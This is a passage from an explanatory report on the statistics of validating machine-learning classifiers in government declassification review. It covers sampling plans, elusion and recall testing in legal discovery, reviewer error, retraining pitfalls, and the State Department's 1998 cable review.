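Based on this sample, the classifier may have released anywhere from about 2.6% to more than 25% of the sensitive documents. Checking four times as many documents (6,000) and finding 12 errors would give the same estimated error rate of 0.2%. But it would roughly halve the uncertainty, narrowing the range for the miss rate to about 6 to 19%.

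This calculation is valid only if reviewers read everything outside the batch and made no mistakes. If they read only part of it, the agency has to estimate the 1,500 from a second sample, and the range gets wider.

### Checking more documents near the threshold

Errors are usually more common just below the threshold than far below it, so it seems wasteful to check both ranges equally. In *stratified sampling*, the agency divides the batch into slices by score, samples each slice separately, and weights each slice's results by its size.

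Suppose the agency splits the 100,000 releases into the 80,000 with the lowest scores and the 20,000 nearest the threshold, and checks 750 from each. Reviewers find 1 error in the low slice and 5 in the high one. The estimate is

80,000 × 1/750 + 20,000 × 5/750 = 107 + 133 = 240 sensitive documents

Without the weights, 6 errors in 1,500 checks would give an estimated error rate of 0.4%, or 400 documents, which is too high because the sample contains a much larger share of risky documents than the full set.

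How much this helps depends on how the agency divides its checks between the two slices. If the low slice contains 60 sensitive documents and the high slice 140, a simple random sample of 1,500 gives an estimate that is typically off by about 115 documents (one standard deviation). With 750 checks in each slice, the typical error falls to about 100, which is as good as a simple sample of nearly 2,000. Reviewers would also find about six errors on average rather than three, and can keep those documents from being released. But if the agency put 1,350 checks in the high slice, near the threshold, and only 150 in the low slice, the typical error would rise to about 185, worse than with a simple sample, because each error found in the low slice would add 533 documents to the estimate.

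Stratifying also makes it harder to give a firm upper limit, because the exact interval for a single sample doesn't apply to a weighted total. A safe alternative is to calculate a limit for each slice, allowing each a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and add the limits together. For the results above, this gives about 900 documents, compared with 520 from the simple sample, even though the two estimates are close. An agency that has to certify a limit may therefore prefer a simple sample and use extra checks near the threshold to catch errors.

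### Passing or rejecting a whole batch

The agency still has to decide how to act on an estimate. Factories that test goods by the lot set a rule for this in advance, called *acceptance sampling*. The inspector checks n items and passes the lot if no more than c are defective. Otherwise the whole lot fails, including the unchecked items.

For document releases, the agency first sets the highest error rate it would tolerate, say 0.5%. It then picks a sampling plan under which a batch with that error rate has at most a 5% chance of passing. Many plans meet this condition, but they differ in how often they reject good batches.

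| Plan | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | at 0.2% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 598 checks, no errors allowed | 5% | 30% | 55% |
| 1,549 checks, up to 3 errors | 5% | 63% | 93% |
| 3,389 checks, up to 10 errors | 5% | 92% | over 99% |

All three plans protect equally well against a batch at the 0.5% limit. But the one with the smallest sample, which allows no errors, would reject 70% of batches with an error rate of 0.2%, well within the limit. The agency would then needlessly have to read 100,000 documents, or lower its threshold and start again. The invented batch, with 3 errors in 1,500 checks, would narrowly fail because its one-sided upper confidence limit of 0.52% is above 0.5%.

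After a rejection, the agency can send the documents nearest the threshold to reviewers and test what is left. It shouldn't just correct the errors it found and release the rest, since a failed test means the unread documents probably contain many more errors.

### Checking more than once

Suppose that after each failed batch, the data scientists retrain the classifier and reviewers check a new sample, until a batch passes. Each test has a 5% chance of passing a batch at the limit, so if retraining doesn't help, the chance that at least one of ten tests passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Retraining may well help, but a pass on the tenth attempt is much weaker evidence that it did than a pass on the first.

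Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, found that lawyers in lawsuits commonly searched until they seemed to have most of the relevant documents, then sampled the unread ones and stopped if the result was good enough. If it wasn't, they added the sample to the training data and continued. Such a review is most likely to stop when a lucky sample makes it look better than it is.

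Checking the results during the work has a similar effect. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, every document in a large collection is relevant and the team wants to find half of them. The team marks a random sample in advance and stops as soon as it has found half of the sample. With a sample of ten, it will on average have found only about 45% of the collection.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among all the tests the agency might run. With ten tests, each gets 0.5%, and a clean sample must contain 1,058 documents instead of 598 to rule out an error rate of 0.5%. That is less than twice the reading per test, because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. An agency that doesn't know how many tests it will need can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and halve the allowance for each later test. The total never reaches 5%, and the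 first three clean samples would need 736, 875 and 1,013 documents.

The agency has to choose the correction before it sees any results. Each test also needs a fresh sample, as a threshold guarantee does. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even a "pass" or "fail" alone reveals something about where the errors are.

### What lawyers learned from the elusion test

Lawyers have argued about these questions for over a decade. A large company in an American lawsuit may have to search millions of documents for the relevant ones it must hand over. In *technology-assisted review*, a classifier ranks the documents, lawyers read from the top, and their decisions retrain the classifier as they go. Eventually they stop, and nobody reads the rest. Lawyers must also search for legally privileged documents, which McDonald and colleagues consider the task most similar to government sensitivity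 review.

To check the unread documents, lawyers draw a random sample and count the relevant ones. The share of the sample that is relevant is called *elusion*. It corresponds to the release error rate, and the statistics are the same. But a relevant document that the lawyers miss stays hidden, whereas a sensitive one that the government's classifier misses becomes public.

Elusion has the same weakness as the release error rate. Grossman and Cormack point out that if 1% of the documents are relevant, a review that finds none of them still has an elusion of only 1%. Courts and researchers therefore also ask for *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Relativity, which sells widely used review software, recommends measuring both and notes in *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* that government regulators in particular often ask for recall.

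There is a practical case for using elusion alone. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article from ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, argues that when relevant documents are very rare, a random sample of the whole collection must be very large to contain enough of them for a useful recall estimate. An elusion sample is easier to interpret and involves less reading of irrelevant documents. This is true, but skipping the recall estimate does not remove the uncertainty about recall.

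### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The best-known protocol comes from an antitrust case about broiler chickens. In its *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), a federal court in Illinois required each side to check its own review in the following way:

1. Divide the collection into documents that the review identified as relevant, documents that a person read and marked as not relevant, and documents that nobody read because the software had excluded them.
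2. Draw 500 documents at random from each of the two groups that people had read or selected as relevant, and 2,000 from the unread group.
3. Mix all 3,000 together, and have a lawyer who knows the case judge them without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had marked it.
4. Multiply the share of relevant documents in each sample by the size of its group. Recall is the estimated number of relevant documents in the first group divided by the total for all three.

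Unlike an elusion test, this protocol also checks the people. Douglas Forrest uses an invented example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* to show how much that can matter.

| Group | Documents | Checked | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked not relevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

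Elusion is 2%. If one trusts the reviewers and counts only the 80,000 relevant documents in the unread group as missed, recall is 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. If one also counts the reviewers' mistakes, recall falls to 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

Gaps like this occur in practice. Forrest cites O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), who compared the two methods on 169,000 documents from a real review. In one comparison, recall was 94% by the elusion-based method and 65% by the fuller one. He also cites a 2026 working paper from the law firm Redgrave, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues. In the review it describes, an elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported 100% recall, but an expert's blind check of a random sample from the whole collection found 64%. The software had shown relevant documents to the reviewers, who had marked them as irrelevant. Forrest advises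 plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, and Grossman, who co-wrote the 2024 study, was the court's special master in the chicken case. But simple arithmetic explains the gap, whichever side one takes.

Judges have begun to agree. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that in April 2025, a judge in a case about insulin prices refused to let Express Scripts exclude documents that had gone through quality control from its sample. She ordered it to follow the Broiler Chicken method and sample all the documents. But parties still disagree about how to validate a review, and in a *Joint Status Report* (2026) filed in July, those in another case asked the court to decide.

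A government could use the same design. Suppose reviewers in the invented example also approved 60,000 documents from the middle band for release. An expert checks 500 of them blind and finds 5 that are sensitive, which suggests about 600 in total. Adding the 200 among the classifier's releases and the 1,500 that reviewers caught gives about 2,300 sensitive documents, of which about 800, or 35%, were approved for release. A sample of the classifier's confident releases alone would have revealed only a quarter of those 800.

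The pass mark is harder to transfer. The Broiler Chicken order treats a recall of 70 to 80% as consistent with a good review, but in declassification that would mean releasing 20 to 30% of the sensitive documents. The order also says that recall alone isn't decisive, and that the parties should consider whether the missed documents are new and important or marginal and duplicative. This matters even more for secrets, since a few grave errors can outweigh hundreds of trivial ones. The order allows validation to be repeated if the first result is poor, but includes no statistical correction for the repeated tests.

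### Certifying a review in advance

The order produces an estimate of recall, without a guarantee. Lewis and colleagues provide one by drawing the sample before the review begins. An expert labels a random sample of the collection until it contains a certain number of relevant documents, and the reviewers don't know which these are. The review may stop only when it has come across enough of them. To have 95% confidence of finding at least 80% of all relevant documents, the review must find:

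| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

The rule fixes the stopping point in advance, which avoids the bias of repeating a test until it passes. A small sample takes less labeling but may require far more reading during the review. In simulations on news articles with an 80% target, the worst of 100 runs on one topic took 14 times as much work with a sample of 14 relevant documents as with a sample of 30. A small sample also makes labeling mistakes more serious. If the review has to find all 14 documents and the reviewers mislabel one, it may never stop.

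An agency could use the same numbers to limit the miss rate when it sets a release threshold. If a random sample contained 50 sensitive documents, the agency could choose the highest threshold that leaves at least 45 of them above it. It could then be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 20%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method works after the classifier has made its decisions. It combines an upper limit for the unread documents with a lower limit for those the classifier selected to give a guaranteed minimum for recall. Both approaches show whether a review has met a target, but not whether the target was worth the effort. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticizes confidence-based rules for this and proposes stopping when further reading would no longer improve the decision that depends on it.

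### When the people checking make mistakes

All these calculations assume that the person who checks a document judges it correctly. Trained reviewers often disagree about sensitivity, so this is rarely true. If e is the true error rate among the releases, s the share of sensitive documents that the reviewers catch, and f the share of harmless documents that they wrongly call sensitive, then on average

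measured rate = e × s + (1 − e) × f

Suppose that 0.7% of the releases are sensitive, and that reviewers catch 70% of these and raise a false alarm on 0.2% of the others. The measured error rate is then 0.49% + 0.20%, or 0.69%. This is close to the true rate only because the missed documents and false alarms nearly cancel out. Reviewers miss 30% of the sensitive documents, and nearly 30% of the errors they report are harmless documents.

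At other error rates, the same reviewers give a misleading result:

| True rate | Sensitive documents caught | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.20% | 0.27% |
| 0.7% | 0.49% | 0.20% | 0.69% |
| 3% | 2.10% | 0.19% | 2.29% |

They make a very good classifier's error rate look almost three times as high as it is, and a poor classifier's look lower than it is. If the true error rate fell by a factor of 30, from 3% to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall by a factor of only 8 or 9.

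If the agency knows s and f, it can reverse the formula:

e = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the invented batch, the measured rate was 0.2%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the formula gives a true rate of zero, so all three errors could be false alarms. A senior reviewer can settle this by looking at the three documents. If they are all sensitive, the formula no longer needs to account for false alarms, and the true rate is 0.2% ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29%, which is 290 documents instead of 200.

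Adjudicating only the documents that reviewers flag therefore biases the rate downward, because it removes the false alarms that had inflated the rate but doesn't add the errors that reviewers missed. To find those errors, a senior reviewer would also have to read a random sample of the documents that the first reviewer passed.

The agency can allow for misses by measuring s with planted documents. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, s is about 80%, but could be as low as 66%. Dividing the batch's upper limit of 580 by 0.66 gives a new upper limit of about 880 sensitive documents. Each of the two limits used in this calculation has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the new limit still holds with 95% confidence, as long as the planted documents are as hard to recognize as the real ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also extend their limit on missed documents to imperfect reviewers, provided the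 agency knows that reviewers catch at least a certain share.

A larger sample can't make up for a low s, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong number. If reviewers recognize only half of the sensitive documents, they could check all 100,000 releases and still find only half of the errors.

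## Retraining the classifier where reviewers disagree with it

Data scientists can use the errors that reviewers find to train the next version of the classifier. A few new labels can change the scores of thousands of similar cables, so an agency needs to know why a reviewer and the classifier disagreed before it adds the reviewer's label to the training set.

### From a disagreement to its cause

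In the invented trade-dispute example, the classifier scored a cable 0.05, and a reviewer who came across it in the quality-control sample wants to withhold it. The record of the disagreement should include the passage at issue, the rule that the reviewer thinks protects it, the score, the version of the classifier, and whether the reviewer knew the classifier's decision. An adjudicator then rules on the cable. What else the agency should change depends on the cause:

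| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's error | The cable describes a source in words that were rare in the training set | Add the adjudicated label and search the other releases for similar wording |
| Reviewer's error | The reviewer didn't know that the department had already published the text | Keep the classifier's decision and check the reviewer's earlier decisions on the subject |
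| Unclear or changed policy | Reviewers read the guidance on trade talks in two ways | Rewrite the guidance and correct the old labels that conflict with it |
| Faulty data | Half of the cable's text is missing from the database | Repair the record and score the cable again |

Some disagreements should not change the classifier. If two experts could reasonably decide a cable either way, the ruling settles that cable but is weak evidence about how to decide others.

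State ran into at least two of these causes. Stein told the advisory committee that some early results looked odd because the classifier flagged cables that seemed fine to release. The transcript from the Office of Government Information Services attributes this to how the data was structured. His colleague David Kirby added that the team had to clean up the names of embassies and consulates in the older cables. At a later event, Federal News Network reports, Stein said that the model matched human decisions about 97% of the time and that some of the other 3% were data problems, though he didn't say how many. State also had a case that fits the policy row. In one check of the 1998 cables, agreement was far lower than expected, and Stehle and colleagues traced this to reviewers who had misread the guidance. Retraining on those reviewers' labels would have taught the classifier the same misreading.

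### Reviewers' mistakes as training labels

The simplest policy is to treat the reviewer as right and add every contradiction to the training set. This works worse as the classifier improves. The reviewers in the earlier example catch 70% of the sensitive documents among the confident releases and raise a false alarm on 0.2% of the others. If 3% of the releases are sensitive, only about 8% of the contradictions are reviewers' mistakes, which would add wrong labels to the training set. That share rises to 29% if 0.7% of the releases are sensitive, and to 74% if 0.1% are.

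If a team over-samples by repeating each exempt example 20 times, it also repeats every harmless cable mislabeled as exempt 20 times. Other harmless cables with similar wording will then score higher in the next round.

Adjudicating disagreements between reviewers and the classifier removes false alarms but not misses. When a reviewer misses a sensitive document, it enters the training set wrongly labeled as a confirmed release.

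Occasional reviewer mistakes scattered across many subjects do little harm, since they largely cancel out in a big training set. A mistake that many reviewers share is worse, because it gives the classifier a consistent pattern to learn.

### Why the new labels don't represent the collection

Even correct labels can mislead the classifier, depending on which documents they come from. Suppose the classifier confidently releases 60% of a collection, and reviewers read 5% of those releases and all of the remaining documents. Only 7% of the new labels then come from the confident releases. Most of the rest come from the middle band, which contains the documents hardest to decide.

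Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. The usual example is bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes from research by Lakkaraju and colleagues. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court, so the data can't show whether the judge was right. Since at least 1983, doctors have used the term verification bias for a similar problem, which arises when only patients who seem ill get the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found that testing a medical model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially distort its measured performance.

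Retraining can make the problem worse from one round to the next. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Put in terms of loans, every applicant would repay, and a single feature divides them into groups of 90% and 10%. The classifier has one adjustable weight, which can either favor the smaller group or treat both alike. If it were trained on everyone's repayment record, it would treat them alike. But a lender who starts with even a slight preference for the smaller group lends only to that group. All of those borrowers repay, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum, and the classifier gives the other 90% the highest probability of default that it can.

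The example is deliberately extreme, but it doesn't depend on applicants changing their behavior in response to the lender, which is the paper's main subject. It is therefore relevant to declassification, where the text of a 1998 cable doesn't change in response to a classifier. The equivalent error is for the classifier to always score one kind of sensitive cable below the release threshold. Nobody reads these cables, so nobody corrects the score. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same worst case in systems where one program decides which proposed actions another may carry out. It recommends giving every proposal, including the lowest-scoring, at least a small chance of going ahead. Choosing randomly among proposals that have already passed the cut-off isn't enough.

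An agency can apply this remedy much more easily than a lender or a judge can. A lender has to risk money on a doubtful applicant to find out whether the applicant would repay, while an agency can learn a document's label by having someone read it before release, as it does for the random sample of confident releases.

State's first training set didn't have the problem, because reviewers had reviewed the cables from 1995 to 1997 by hand. For cables from 1998 on, the classifier determined much of what people read. The random sample will become more important as the fully reviewed years become less relevant.

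### Weighting the labels

A team can correct for uneven reading by giving each labeled document a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ the probability that a reviewer would read the document

If reviewers check 5% of the confident releases, each document they check has a weight of 20 because it represents itself and 19 unread documents. A middle-band document, which reviewers always read, has a weight of 1.

Suppose that 220 cables in a collection concern fishing rights, of which the classifier releases 200 and sends 20 to reviewers:

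| | Cables | Read | Sensitive among those read | Weight | Estimated sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident release | 200 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Middle band | 20 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 220 | 30 | 5 | | 5 |

Of the 30 labeled cables about fishing rights, 5 are sensitive, so without weights the rate is 17% and the subject looks risky. With weights, the estimate is 5 in 220, or 2.3%. If 2 of the 200 releases are sensitive, the true rate is 7 in 220, or 3.2%, which is much closer to the weighted estimate.

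Weighted estimates are right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. The ten checked releases have about a 10% chance of including one of the two sensitive cables, which would count as 20 and raise the estimate to 25 in 220, or 11%. A mislabeled cable in the sample would also count as 20 mistakes, so senior reviewers should check the labels with the highest weights first.

The method also requires knowing how likely each document was to be selected. If a specialist pulls 50 cables because of something in the news, those probabilities are unknown, so no weighting can make the 50 representative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this situation, in which a decision-maker, such as a judge, knows things that the data doesn't record. Some measures of performance can then be narrowed only to a range. The specialist's labels are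 still useful for training, but the agency should record where they came from.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose another remedy, for cases where some labels will never be available. They give a range for the probability that a missing label is positive, rather than guessing the label, and train the model to minimize the loss under pessimistic assumptions within that range. The narrower the ranges and the fewer the missing labels, the closer the result must be to a model trained on all the labels. In a lending experiment, the method performed almost as well as training with every label. An agency might take its range from the quality-control sample, but the range has to hold for each kind of document, because an upper limit of 0.58% for all releases is compatible with a rate of 50% for a subject with few documents.

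### Choosing documents that teach the most

Active learning lets the classifier pick the documents that reviewers label next, so that it learns more from each one. A common method is uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale tested on ten categories of text in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994). One version, margin sampling, picks the documents with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two labels. A document scored 0.55 has a gap of 0.10, and one scored 0.05 has a gap of 0.90, so reviewers would label the first before the second. Sending the middle band to reviewers has a similar effect, although State does it to get decisions on those cables rather than to train the classifier.

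McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2018), in *Active Learning Strategies for Technology Assisted Sensitivity Review*, tested several methods on 3,801 British government documents, of which 502 were sensitive. They simulated the review using decisions government reviewers had already made. In each round, the program selected 20 documents, received their labels and retrained. They repeated the experiment on 25 samples of 2,500 documents and measured balanced accuracy on 500 others.

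Margin sampling peaked at a balanced accuracy of about 0.70 after 1,700 documents. The classifier reached that level after 820 when it also gave extra weight to informative words in the passages that reviewers had marked as sensitive. This makes sense, because a label for a whole document doesn't show which sentence was the problem. But accuracy fell noticeably after the early peak, and the average balanced accuracy over the whole review was 0.650 with the marked passages and 0.648 without them. The marked passages therefore help mainly when an agency stops labeling early.

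The experiment provides weaker evidence about which method of choosing documents is best. Margin sampling did much better than a method based on entropy, another measure of uncertainty. After 250 documents, margin sampling had reached 0.59, while the entropy method was still at 0.50, no better than chance. But with only two labels, both measures depend solely on how far the probability is from 0.5, so they should pick the same documents. The difference probably comes from how the program calculated its scores. The researchers also didn't test random selection, so the results can't show how much less reading active learning would require.

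Active learning determines the order in which reviewers read documents, so a reviewer who needs to see related documents together may get them weeks apart. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *Active Learning Stopping Strategies for Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*, looked for rules for when an agency should stop active learning and let reviewers choose the order again. They used the same collection with a different type of classifier.

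| When active learning stops | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the best point, known only afterwards | 0.786 | 0.281 | 0.729 |
| After all 2,500 documents | 0.757 | 0.282 | 0.722 |
| When average confidence stops rising | 0.786 | 0.263 | 0.714 |
| When predictions stop changing | 0.714 | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| When the classifier gets three batches in a row right | 0.586 | 0.174 | 0.566 |

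The rule based on average confidence did nearly as well as labeling every document. But even at its best, the classifier missed about a fifth of the sensitive documents, and nearly three-quarters of the documents it flagged were harmless. Active learning can get a classifier to its best performance sooner, but that may still not be good enough to release documents that no one has read.

Lawyers commonly use a different version, continuous active learning, in which reviewers keep labeling the documents that rank highest until few relevant ones remain. *Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review* (2019) concluded that active learning may be best for starting a model but not for running the whole review.

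### Separating training from testing

McDonald and colleagues also point out that documents chosen by active learning can't serve as a representative test set, because the program selected them for their effect on training. A random sample is representative, but the data scientists can't test the classifier on it once they have used it for training.

In the earlier example, reviewers checked 1,500 of 100,000 releases and found three errors. If the data scientists add all 1,500 labels to the training set, the retrained classifier may get every one right simply because it was trained on them. Anyone who treated this as a new test would conclude that the error rate was below 0.2%. But the sample suggested that about 197 of the unread releases were also sensitive, and the perfect score doesn't show whether the retrained classifier would catch any of them.

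To check the retrained classifier, State had it score the sample it had just learned from along with the rest of the 1998 cables. In his article for the American Historical Association, Charlston calls this "an easy check" on the software. Failure would have shown that something was badly wrong, but passing was weak evidence that the classifier worked, because almost any classifier does well on its own training examples.

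The agency can avoid the problem by using each sample for testing first and for training afterwards. Once reviewers have tested the current version, the data scientists can train on the labels, and reviewers draw a new sample to test the next version. Alternatively, the agency can divide a sample at random before anyone sees the results. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari keep the two parts strictly separate, using "design" labels to build the program and other labels to certify it. Dividing the sample leaves fewer documents for testing. If 1,000 of the 1,500 documents go to training, finding no errors in the other 500 only rules out error rates above about 0.6%.

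Related documents should all go in either the training set or the test set. If a cable is in the training set and a near-identical follow-up is in the test set, the classifier can label the follow-up correctly just because it was trained on the original.

### Setting the thresholds again

After retraining, the same score can correspond to a different probability that a cable is exempt. Suppose a team balances its training set by keeping 5% of the declassified cables. The next year it has many more exempt examples from the middle band, so it keeps 10%. Under the correction formula for under-sampling, a score of 0.05 corresponded to a probability of 0.26% in the first year and corresponds to 0.52% in the second. If the release threshold stays at 0.05, the agency has doubled the risk it accepts at the threshold without deciding to.

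Retraining can also move many documents across the threshold. In State's review of the 1998 cables, the share of confident decisions rose from 61% to more than 91%. Most of the additional decisions concerned cables that the earlier version had classified as uncertain, so an error rate measured on the original releases is a poor guide to the error rate among them. After each retraining, the agency has to choose the thresholds again using labeled documents the new version wasn't trained on, and then check a fresh sample of the releases.

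### When the classifier trains on its own decisions

State's first classifier learned only from people's decisions, but an agency that trains a new classifier on its archive a few years later will find human and machine decisions mixed together. Reviewers decided about 20% of the 1998 cables, and the department accepted the classifier's decisions on the other 80%. If data scientists trained a new classifier on all of these as if they were human decisions, most of the labels would come from the earlier classifier.

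Suppose the classifier wrongly releases 40 cables about secret fishing deals, and reviewers check 5% of the releases. They will find about two of the 40. If the data scientists also use the classifier's unchecked decisions as labels, the next training set will contain 2 of these cables marked "exempt" and 38 marked "declassify", so the next version will learn that such a cable has only a 5% chance of being sensitive. If they use only the human decisions, both examples will be marked "exempt".

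The classifier's errors tend to involve the same kinds of document, so they reinforce each other when its releases are used as training labels. Its correct releases are less useful for training than their accuracy suggests, since they mostly repeat patterns it has already learned. This is true even though most of the releases are correct. On the 1997 cables, reviewers disagreed with only 0.71% of them, and human labels may contain as many errors.

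A machine decision can also enter the training set through a reviewer who accepts a wrong "not sensitive" prediction. The archive will then record the label as human. No one has measured how often this happens at State. An agency can limit these errors by recording who made each decision and whether that person had seen the classifier's prediction, and by giving the most weight to labels from blind review.

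The US Department of State lists labeling training data among the tasks that people still do. This suggests that State doesn't train on unchecked decisions, though its slides don't give a rule for the accepted 80%.

### Learning to withhold too much

The other loop starts with reviewers. If they have withheld harmless documents for years, a classifier trained on their decisions will give similar documents high scores. If the agency then withholds those documents too, it creates more examples of the same habit.

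Research on older cables shows that a program can learn how officials mark documents. Souza and colleagues used their program to predict those markings and found that negotiations, military operations and high-level communications were more likely to be classified. This doesn't show how many of the markings were justified, and the program would have learned unjustified markings as readily as justified ones.

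State's results are weaker evidence. In the 1997 test, the classifier withheld some cables that reviewers had declassified, which Charlston attributes to a deliberately protective design. But the test can't show whether the reviewers had withheld too much, because their decisions were the standard for correctness. State's figures also don't show whether withholding increased from one round of retraining to the next.

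The loop may be less harmful in practice, for several reasons. If one reviewer in ten withholds routine trade reports, the classifier learns that such a report has about a 10% chance of being exempt, which is far too low for it to withhold the report confidently. Training averages out the habits of individual reviewers, but not habits the whole office shares. State's reviewers also check every proposed withholding. Charlston reports that the project drew attention to inconsistencies and errors in human decisions, and Stein said it led the department to ask what was still sensitive after 25 years. A classifier can therefore help expose excessive secrecy if someone is willing to question the old labels.

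Appeals and lawsuits can supply corrections. Lauren Harper, then at the National Security Archive, a group that requests and publishes government records, asked State whether its FOIA pilot learned from contested decisions. Stein called it "a great idea" but said the department hadn't done it yet. Successful appeals would give the classifier examples of wrongful withholding, but they wouldn't be representative, because people appeal only when they know about a document and want it enough to contest the decision. To estimate how common wrongful withholding is, the agency would need a random sample of its withheld documents and a reviewer from outside the office that withheld them.

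### Changes in the documents and in the rules

Drift occurs in declassification because each batch of cables comes from a later year and covers different topics, and because the government's concerns change from one year's review to the next. Either change could make State's first classifier wrong about a 1998 cable reviewed in 2023.

McDonald and colleagues give Brexit as an example of the second kind. Once Britain had to negotiate its departure from the European Union, old remarks about its partners could become more sensitive. Changes in the law can have the same effect. Stein warned the committee that information the government released decades ago could become sensitive again, so a model shouldn't treat everything about a country as safe because it once was.

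Reviewers can add labels to cover a new topic, but when an existing topic changes in sensitivity, its old labels can become wrong. Suppose the training set contains 900 declassified cables about a border dispute that has recently flared up again, and reviewers add 50 new ones marked "exempt". The classifier will assign cables on the dispute about a 5% chance of being sensitive, even if reviewers would now withhold nearly all of them. To correct this, the agency has to relabel or remove the 900 old cables.

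Data scientists can check for some warning signs before anyone reads a document. These include changes in the average score, the size of the middle band, or the share of words absent from the training set. They can also train a second classifier to tell last year's cables from this year's. If it does no better than chance, it has found no difference between them. Better results show that something has changed, though the change may be as minor as the name of the secretary of state.

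Repeating such a test on every batch raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 batches is 64%. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) reports a false-alarm rate above 60% in simulations of repeated testing with an ordinary method. The agency can divide the 5% among the planned tests, as with repeated quality checks, or use a method designed for data that arrives in batches.

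A change in the rules alters the correct decision but not the text, so the agency cannot detect it from the text alone and needs the quality-control sample. If reviewers check 1,500 releases in each batch and normally find about three errors, the agency could investigate whenever they find eight or more. This would happen in about 1% of batches if the error rate stayed the same, 26% if it doubled, and 68% if it tripled. A doubling could therefore easily go unnoticed for several batches. The reviewers also have to know the new rule, or they will apply the old one and agree with the classifier.

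A change that affects only one small subject is even harder to see. If 100 of the 100,000 releases concern the border dispute, a sample of 1,500 will contain one or two of them on average and has about a 22% chance of containing none. So the officials who follow the dispute have to tell the review program when the dispute has become sensitive again. The program should then send every cable on the subject to a person until the data scientists have retrained the classifier.

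State had started to move in this direction by June 2024, when it was designing a dashboard to monitor the system. Altamirano Rayo also suggested that the department's historians could advise the data scientists on world events in the year under review. That would help with new topics, but the data scientists would still have to learn about changes in current sensitivities from the diplomats who work on them.

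## A full cycle: the State Department's 1998 cables

The State Department reviewed its 1998 cables in 2023, and its staff have published enough figures for readers to follow the work from the first sample to the final decisions. Stehle and colleagues report two rounds of quality control with retraining in between. Charlston describes the earlier steps in his article for the American Historical Association.

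### Sorting the cables

In March 2023, reviewers read a sample of the 1998 cables by hand, and data scientists used their decisions to retrain the classifier. Neither account gives the size of that sample. The classifier then scored all 121,536 cables in 20 minutes, which Charlston equates to a year's work for the review team. With high confidence, it marked 72,891 cables for release and 1,427 for withholding. It left the other 47,218 undecided.

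*Using Machine Learning for Document Reviews and Searches* (Stein, 2023), a slide presentation given that June, lists thresholds of 0.01 and 0.90 for this run, the same as in the 1997 test. The slides show question marks instead of error rates because reviewers had not yet made decisions on these cables, so there was nothing to compare the classifier's decisions with.

### The first check

Reviewers checked all 1,427 proposed withholdings and a random sample of 1,587 releases. The team set the sample size with a power analysis, which calculates how many cases a check needs to detect a problem of a given size. Stehle and colleagues give the result as 2.5% of the classifier's predictions. The 1,587 cables are only 2.2% of the releases, but both groups together, 3,014 cables, are 2.5% of the year's collection, which may explain the figure.

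The table shows both rounds of checks. The last two columns are arithmetic from the published percentages.

| Group checked | Cables | Expected agreement | Actual agreement | Disagreements expected | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases, before retraining | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% | about 11 | 1 or 2 |
| Withholdings, before retraining | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% | about 265 | 187 |
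| Releases, after retraining | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% | about 20 | 10 or 11 |
| Withholdings, after retraining | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% | about 61 | about 170 |

The expected rates for the first check match the results of the 1997 test. Reviewers rejected about one in eight of the withholdings. If they were right, reading all of the withholdings kept 187 cables from staying closed without good reason.

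The result for the releases is harder to interpret. If the classifier had made errors at the 1997 rate, only about one in 900 samples of 1,587 cables would have produced two or fewer disagreements. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and three others are better.

One explanation is that the classifier learned about the 1998 cables from the March sample. This is plausible if Charlston is right about the order of events. But Stehle and colleagues describe the initial model as trained on decisions about cables from 1995 to 1997, and don't mention the March sample. If that model wasn't trained on any 1998 cables, this explanation fails. If it was, some of the same cables may also have been in the quality-control sample, which would have made the classifier look more accurate than it was.

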